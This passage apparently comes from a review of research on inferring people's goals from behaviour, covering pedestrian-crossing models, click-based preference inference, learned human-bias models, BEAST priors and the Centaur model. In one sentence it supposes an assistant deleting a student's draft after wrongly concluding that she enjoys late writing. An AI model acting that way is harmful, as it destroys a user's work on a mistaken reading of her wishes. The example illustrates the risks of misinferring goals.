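This model extended *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (2023), and *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) added the mechanics of walking. Both papers used experiments in which the car did not respond to the pedestrian. On a real road, the driver may slow down because a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb, and the pedestrian may speed up because the driver has slowed down.

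In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) used the recorded paths of pedestrians and vehicles at a real zebra crossing without traffic lights. They trained a simulated pedestrian and a simulated driver together, so that each adapted to the other. The version with limits on both vision and movement reproduced the recorded interactions best of the four they tested. Limits on movement made changes of speed smoother, and limits on vision made both road users more cautious and their behaviour more variable.

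A field record like this contains much less about each person than an experiment does. The paths show where people walked but not where they looked, and some pedestrians began with the car behind them. Wang and colleagues therefore let the simulated pedestrian choose where to look. They also fitted a distribution of limits for the whole population, because they couldn't rely on seeing the same person cross many times. That is enough to simulate a realistic crowd. But if one woman slows down early, she may see badly, be in no hurry or be politely letting the car go first, and we can't tell which from a single crossing.

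Wang and colleagues also criticise earlier models used to infer goals from recorded near-misses for assuming that road users could see everything relevant. Under that assumption, a pedestrian who misjudged a car's distance and stepped out would seem to care little about being hit. A model that includes visual noise can instead explain her behaviour as a misjudgement, but a researcher would still need some evidence about what she saw to show that this explanation is correct.

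### Clicks and preferences

Online platforms record behaviour on the largest scale, and they often use these records to infer what people would like to see next. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that the platforms' algorithms predict clicks when the aim is to identify preferences. They call identifying preferences an inversion problem because it requires working back from behaviour to a mental state that the data don't contain. They compare it to sonar, where working out an object's distance from an echo requires knowing how sound travels through water.

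Their main example is an imaginary pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist crisps, so she has always bought only a few small bags. The pantry's software correctly predicts that she will eat whatever crisps are in the house, and orders more and larger bags. She ends up eating far more than she wants to. More data would improve the software's predictions but would not correct its mistake of treating what she eats as what she wants.

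Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. The algorithm that ordered users' feeds ranked posts by friends of another race lower in the United States, and ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users in India, even after the auditors controlled for users' interest in the content. When asked, users said they valued posts from their own group and the other group about equally. The auditors did not find the same pattern in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately. In a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the feed algorithm had learned from quick, automatic reactions.

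A theory of cognitive limits can help most where researchers can measure the limit. People tend to look at the first few results of a web search and stop, so the top result gets clicks partly because of its position. Suppose that 30 per cent of users click the first result and 12 per cent click the fifth. If eye-tracking shows that everyone looks at the first but only 20 per cent look at the fifth, then 60 per cent of those who saw the fifth result clicked it, twice the rate for the first, and it may well be the better result. Kleinberg and colleagues report that search engines have improved their rankings by correcting for position, even though nobody can recover everything a searcher wants.

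Limits on deliberation are harder to handle. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing quick actions, such as clicks, with slower ones, such as comments. Suppose users' responses to the two groups of friends differ by 8 percentage points for clicks and 4 for comments. For a fully deliberate choice, the gap might be zero, or it might level off at 3. No recorded action is fully deliberate, so the analyst can't tell which from the data alone and needs a mathematical theory of how bias changes with deliberation. Kleinberg and colleagues say that psychology has few theories this precise and that, to their knowledge, nobody has formal techniques for combining such theories with machine learning to solve inversion problems.

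Computational rationality offers a way to model cognitive limits, by assuming that deliberation takes time and effort and working out when it is worth it. However, most of its existing models concern eyesight, memory, movement and planning. Limits of these kinds don't explain why a woman eats crisps when she can see them clearly and remembers that she will regret eating them. A model without a limit on self-control would infer from her eating that she wants crisps. Adding that limit could also explain why she bought small bags, a precaution she wouldn't need if she could stop whenever she liked.

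The analyst must still decide whether the woman's behaviour in the shop or her behaviour with the open bag shows her real goal. Kleinberg and colleagues choose her behaviour in the shop, because they define preferences as what people would choose if they thought more deliberately. They accept that nobody can measure true preferences. Their definition is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and a theory of cognitive limits can't supply it.

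One proposed partial check is to ask a small sample of users what they value, learn how their answers relate to their recorded behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else. The analyst can then test an inferred goal against something other than clicks. But people may give the answers they think they should, especially about race or religion. Answering a survey is also behaviour, so inferring a preference from it requires a forward model too.

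## Comparisons with models learned from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the harm that a theory of the wrong limit can do. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. She probably underestimated the work, a mistake psychologists call the planning fallacy. An observer who instead assumes that people overvalue immediate rewards may conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant with that belief might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

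The alternative is to learn from behaviour how people turn goals into actions, without first choosing a theory of, say, impatience or excessive optimism. The best argument for it is that no list of cognitive limits is complete. Most computationally rational models include only one or two limits, and an observer who uses them is liable to mistake the effects of any others for part of the person's goal. As records of behaviour grow, a large enough neural network could learn any regular tendency from them, including tendencies that psychologists haven't named.

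### Learning the planner along with the goal

Because of the impossibility theorem, Shah and colleagues could not drop every assumption about the planner. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This still allows the reversed explanation, in which she works against the opposite of her real goal. They tried to exclude it in one version by assuming that she is close to optimal, and in the other by telling the observer what she wanted in some of the tasks.

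Researchers have represented the planner with a value iteration network. A computer can solve a small Markov decision process by repeatedly updating the value of each square on a map from the values of its neighbours. The network has this procedure built in but learns the details of the updates from examples. Researchers can hold the goals fixed and adjust the network until it reproduces a person's actions, or hold the network fixed and adjust the goals.

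For the version with some known goals, they trained the network on 7,000 tasks and then inferred the goals in 1,000 others. For the version with no known goals, they first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, and then adjusted the network and the goals together to fit 8,000 tasks.

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a gain or a loss. Two of the five biases concerned temptation. A naive person set off for a large reward and got stuck at a small one on the way, while a sophisticated one foresaw this and took a longer, more dangerous route. An overconfident person underestimated the chance of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it. A short-sighted person saw only nearby rewards. Shah and colleagues added an optimal person and a noisy version of each of the six, making 12 types in total.

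To score an inferred goal, they had an optimal planner pursue it and measured how much of the highest possible true reward the planner earned. The table shows averages of their results.

| How the observer modelled the person | All 12 people | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on perfect rationality | 67% | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained on Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 75% | 85% |
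| Network that learned the planner, some goals known | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learned the planner, no goals known | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner assuming near-perfect rationality | 72% | 96% | 48% |

On average, learning the planner did better than assuming a wrong one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was much smaller than the loss from using a network that could only plan approximately. For the optimal person without noise, the exact planner recovered goals worth 98 per cent of the possible reward, and the learned planners about 87 per cent. The exact planner also did better for all five biased people without noise, even though its assumption about them was wrong.

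That conclusion doesn't hold for the noisy simulated people, for whom the exact planner's score fell to 48 per cent while the learned planners stayed at 86 per cent or more. Shah and colleagues didn't report results for an exact planner adjusted to the noise, which would have been a fairer comparison. The simulated people also had the same bias in every task, but real people probably have different habits for different tasks.

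The study is now mainly of historical interest, because its results depended heavily on the neural planners of 2019. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between flexible learning and known human biases, and some later work took that approach. Latent inference budget models, for example, estimate how long people search but keep the search algorithm fixed. Chan and colleagues gave a reason to model people's biases as well as their goals. In one of their examples, a person stands near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person backs away whatever the rewards are worth, but an optimist heads for the larger reward, which reveals which one is larger.

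### Why good predictions can come with the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted behaviour on maps with the same rewards but different walls. The best predictor was a network that learned the planner and the goals together without first learning to act optimally. It predicted 72 per cent of the optimal person's actions, but the goals it inferred were worth less than 3 per cent of the possible reward. The exact planner predicted only 26 per cent of the actions but inferred goals worth 98 per cent of the possible reward. Many squares have several equally good moves, which may explain part of the exact planner's low accuracy but not why the best predictor inferred such poor goals.

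Such a network is trained only to predict actions, and by the impossibility theorem a wrong pair of planner and goal can predict them as well as the right one. The pair it learns therefore depends on where training starts, which is why starting with a near-optimal planner helped.

Suppose a man leaves his packed lunch in the fridge on 60 per cent of workdays, and a model predicts this rate exactly. The prediction is equally accurate whether he forgets the lunch or would rather eat out, but a reminder would help him in the first case and only annoy him in the second.

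Days with reminders would be more informative. If he takes the lunch on 95 per cent of them, forgetting becomes the better explanation. A learned model trained on such days could also predict the effect of a reminder without separating his goal from his memory, and that may be all an assistant needs to decide whether to remind him. But he might be taking the lunch only to please whoever made it, in which case an assistant that assumed he likes sandwiches would be wrong about what to buy for dinner.

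### Starting a network from a psychological theory

A theory can also supply a network's starting point, from which the network then learns from data. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, did this for choices between gambles, such as choosing between an even chance of winning or losing $100 and getting nothing for certain. Their theory was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a model that estimates the average payoff of each gamble and adds four human tendencies, including assuming the worst outcome and treating all outcomes as equally likely.

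"Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions" used BEAST, a model of how people choose between gambles, to predict how often people would choose each gamble in about 100,000 new pairs. It trained a network to reproduce those predictions, then continued training the network in very small steps on real human choices. The first set of human data, from a 2015 competition, had 90 pairs. A similar network trained only on the human choices had a mean squared error of 0.0739, or a typical error of 27 percentage points in the share of people choosing a gamble. BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099, or 10 points, and the pretrained network 0.0053, or 7 points. On a 2018 set of 210 pairs, the error was 0.0070 for an updated BEAST, 0.0057 for the competition's winner and 0.0048 for the pretrained network.

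These test sets were small enough for chance to affect the results. When Bourgin and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 210 problems from their own larger collection, choices13k, BEAST's error varied widely between samples. The collection contains 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 pairs of gambles. The researchers used 80 per cent of the pairs for training and the rest for testing.

With 1 per cent of the training data, or about 100 pairs, the error was 0.039 for a network that started from random values and 0.016 for one that started from BEAST. With a quarter of the data, the advantage of starting from BEAST shrank to 0.0009, and with all of it, the errors were 0.00947 and 0.00945. Starting from BEAST reduced the data and training time needed, but with enough choices to train on, the network did almost as well without it.

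Bourgin and colleagues call the starting point a "cognitive model prior". A structural prior permanently rules out other models, whereas the pretrained network can move away from any part of BEAST that predicts badly, which protects it from a mistaken theory.

The network also does not represent goals separately. It predicts the share of people who will choose one of two gambles from the gambles' payoffs and probabilities. Suppose a woman is indifferent between doing nothing and an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. She may care twice as much about each dollar lost as about each dollar won, or she may value all dollars equally but feel that the chance of losing is two in three. The network can predict her choice without representing either explanation.

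Ho and Griffiths describe a way to keep the goal separate. The modeller fixes the form of a theory and lets a network learn one part of it. Under expected utility theory, for example, the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to

exp(Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ))

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ, and a network learns the utility function u from people's choices. This gives an explicit goal, but only on the assumption that people perceive the probabilities correctly. If the modeller also lets the network learn how people distort the probabilities, as in prospect theory, the same choices can yield a different u.

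### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, extended learning from behaviour to a much wider range of tasks. They compiled Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language, in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They then created Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict what each participant did next. They trained only the parameters they added, which amounted to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

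The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. The average negative log-likelihood of a choice, where lower is better, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. Centaur did better than those models in all but one experiment.

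Centaur also did well on some tasks outside its training data. One was a familiar experiment about spaceships and treasure, retold with magic carpets, where Centaur scored 0.51 and the psychological model 0.61 (lower is better). In another, people chose repeatedly between three options with uncertain rewards, while the most similar experiments in the training data had two. Centaur scored 0.42 and the psychological model 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 that comes from guessing. The researchers had also kept logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur did better than Llama on it (1.65 against 1.92), but they had no psychological model to compare it with.

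In these tests, Centaur predicted each choice from the person's actual earlier behaviour. Binz and colleagues also had it simulate whole runs from its own earlier choices, which is harder because small errors can build up. In one task that involved exploring two options, it earned 54.1 points on average, while people earned 52.8. In another, the simulated participants showed the same mixture of learning strategies as real ones.

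Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where human limits matter. O'Grady (2025) reports in the *Science* article *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. Bowers also said that the right prompt could make it respond in 1 millisecond. Their paper, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that the basic constraints of human cognition do not apply to the model, and that nobody had tested it severely on the effects that matter most to psychological theory. It adds that even a model that passed such tests might explain nothing.

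The result with digits isn't surprising, because a language model can use any part of the text it has been given and nothing in its design makes it lose the eighth digit. It may still predict people accurately in experiments like those it learned from, which recorded when people forgot. Goal inference runs into trouble in new situations. Suppose a woman reads a 12-digit code and asks to see it again a minute later. A forward model that predicts that she will remember all 12 digits would point to some other reason for asking, such as doubt about whether the code is genuine.

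Other critics question what produces the accurate predictions. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises one possibility in its title. For instance, if participants often repeat their last choice, a model could predict many of their choices from that habit, without using the instructions that set their goal. It would then predict poorly what they would do with a different goal. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) challenges the inference that a model that reproduces human behaviour also shares the mechanisms of human thought.

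Binz and colleagues don't appear to have published a direct reply to the memory and reaction-time tests. Their paper presents a predictive model of behaviour as a first step towards a theory, and Binz told *Science* that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people or to develop new theories. Centaur doesn't need a human memory span for these uses, as long as researchers check its predictions on people afterwards. Using it to infer a person's goals without testing that person afterwards would be much riskier.

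### Data, cost and new situations

The two approaches have different costs and fail in different ways.

| | Built from a theory of limits | Learned from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 21 people for the menu experiment | 13,006 pairs of gambles for choices13k, 10.7 million choices for Centaur |
| Computing | Six hours to train one simulated menu user, repeated for each set of limits | About five days on one processor to adapt Llama, plus Llama's own training |
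| New situations | The modeller derives a new strategy from the same limits | The network extends patterns from its training data |
| Typical error | A missing limit looks like part of the goal | Behaviour becomes unlike a person's outside the range of the data |

How much data a learned model needs depends on the task. Ho and Griffiths report that psychological models usually predicted best when modellers had 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, while fairly ordinary machine learning predicted best with 210. With about 10,000, a network with no built-in theory predicted better than every existing psychological model. A mixture of classic theories did equally well with far less data. An assistant may have only a few dozen choices from its user, which favours theory, although a learned model can compensate by using data from thousands of other people.

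Learned models can take less work to use. For example, researchers can describe a new task to Centaur in words, with no simulated practice. But Centaur only predicts choices. To infer a person's goal with it, an observer would have to describe each candidate goal in the instructions and compare how probable the person's behaviour is under each one. This would work only if changing the stated goal changed Centaur's predictions in the way it would change people's choices.

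Ho and Griffiths expect learned models to have trouble in new situations, because generalising requires knowing what causes people's decisions. Centaur's results weaken this argument, since the psychological model was the one that generalised badly in the task with three options. However, all of Centaur's tests were psychology experiments written out as text. A theory of eyesight can predict what happens when someone dims the lights in a kitchen, a change that Centaur's training data, Psych-101, is unlikely to contain in any form.

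Errors in a theory are also easier to find than errors in a model learned from data, because the limits a theory assumes are explicit. A researcher who suspects that a walker's eyesight is worse than the theory assumes can test it. Bowers and colleagues discovered that Centaur lacked a memory limit because they thought of asking it for long strings of digits, and nothing in the model indicates what else to test.

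### Using learned models to repair theories

A model that predicts people's choices well can show where a theory falls short, even if the model itself explains little. If a neural network predicts a choice well and the theory predicts it badly, the theory has probably missed a pattern, whereas if both predict it badly, the person may have acted at random. Agrawal and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2020 and called it *scientific regret minimization*. Ho and Griffiths describe its use on more than 10 million judgements about which pedestrians a driverless car should spare.

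Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, automated the process of using Centaur to improve theories. In the experiment they used, participants judged which of two invented products was better after seeing whether each of four experts approved or disapproved of each product. When an expert's two ratings differed, the four experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time respectively. The researchers began with three simple theories of how people make this judgement. For each theory, their method selected the choices that Centaur predicted much better than the theory did. Qwen3-32B, a language model designed for reasoning, then used those choices to revise the theory's computer code. The method repeated these steps five times.

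The theories were scored with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The revised theories averaged 80.7, Centaur scored 72.5, and the best revised theory scored 71.7. That theory was the best of 30 attempts and was scored on the same choices that had guided its revision, so some of its success may be luck.

Many of the revised theories gave extra weight to the best expert. Suppose only the best expert approves of product A, and only the next two approve of product B. A person who adds up the experts' reliabilities prefers B, by 1.5 to 0.9. If she doubles the weight of the best expert, she prefers A, by 1.8 to 1.5. People's choices seemed to fall somewhere between adding up all the evidence and following the best expert alone.

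Such a rule is much easier to inspect than Centaur, but it can still be interpreted in more than one way. A participant may rely on the best expert to save effort, which would reflect a cognitive limit, or because she believes that the other three copy one another. Binz, Rmus and colleagues tested the method on one task, where they already knew the participants' goal. To infer goals with it, someone would have to decide which parts of the rewritten code describe what people want.

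### Language models that propose goals

A learned model can also propose goals, which a planner then evaluates. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) use this approach to teach a robot arm from one to three demonstrations. For example, a person might place a spatula and then a brush upright in a pot. The robot has to infer whether she wanted the utensils in order of size, in that particular order, or just off the table.

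A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, generates short computer programs that represent possible intentions. Each program turns a scene into a list of goals, subgoals and constraints. A planner scores how reasonable the demonstration would be if the program were correct, and the vision-language model uses these scores to generate better programs. The method approximates Bayes' rule, with the program as the goal and the planner's score as the likelihood.

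Suppose that in three demonstrations with two utensils each, she always puts the larger one in first. Someone with no preference about order would do this one time in eight, so the demonstrations are eight times as likely if she is ordering by size. An observer who initially thought size order a quarter as likely as no preference would now think it twice as likely.

Theories of cognitive limits restrict the planner but not the goal. Zandonati and colleagues narrow down the goals using the common-sense knowledge in the vision-language model, which is much more likely to generate "put the utensils away by size" than a list of arbitrary hand movements.

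They tested whether the robot could then do the task in new scenes with different objects. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three, than that of robots whose vision-language models planned without this scoring. This is a better test of an inferred goal than predicting the next movement, because a robot that had learned the wrong goal would often do the wrong thing in a new scene.

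However, the planner's account of human limits is simple. It uses Boltzmann noise for both the choice of plan and the movements that carry it out, but does not model memory or eyesight. As a result, a person who forgot the brush and added it at the end would seem to have wanted it last. The demonstrations also came from people trying to show the robot what to do, whereas someone cooking dinner has no reason to make her intentions so clear.
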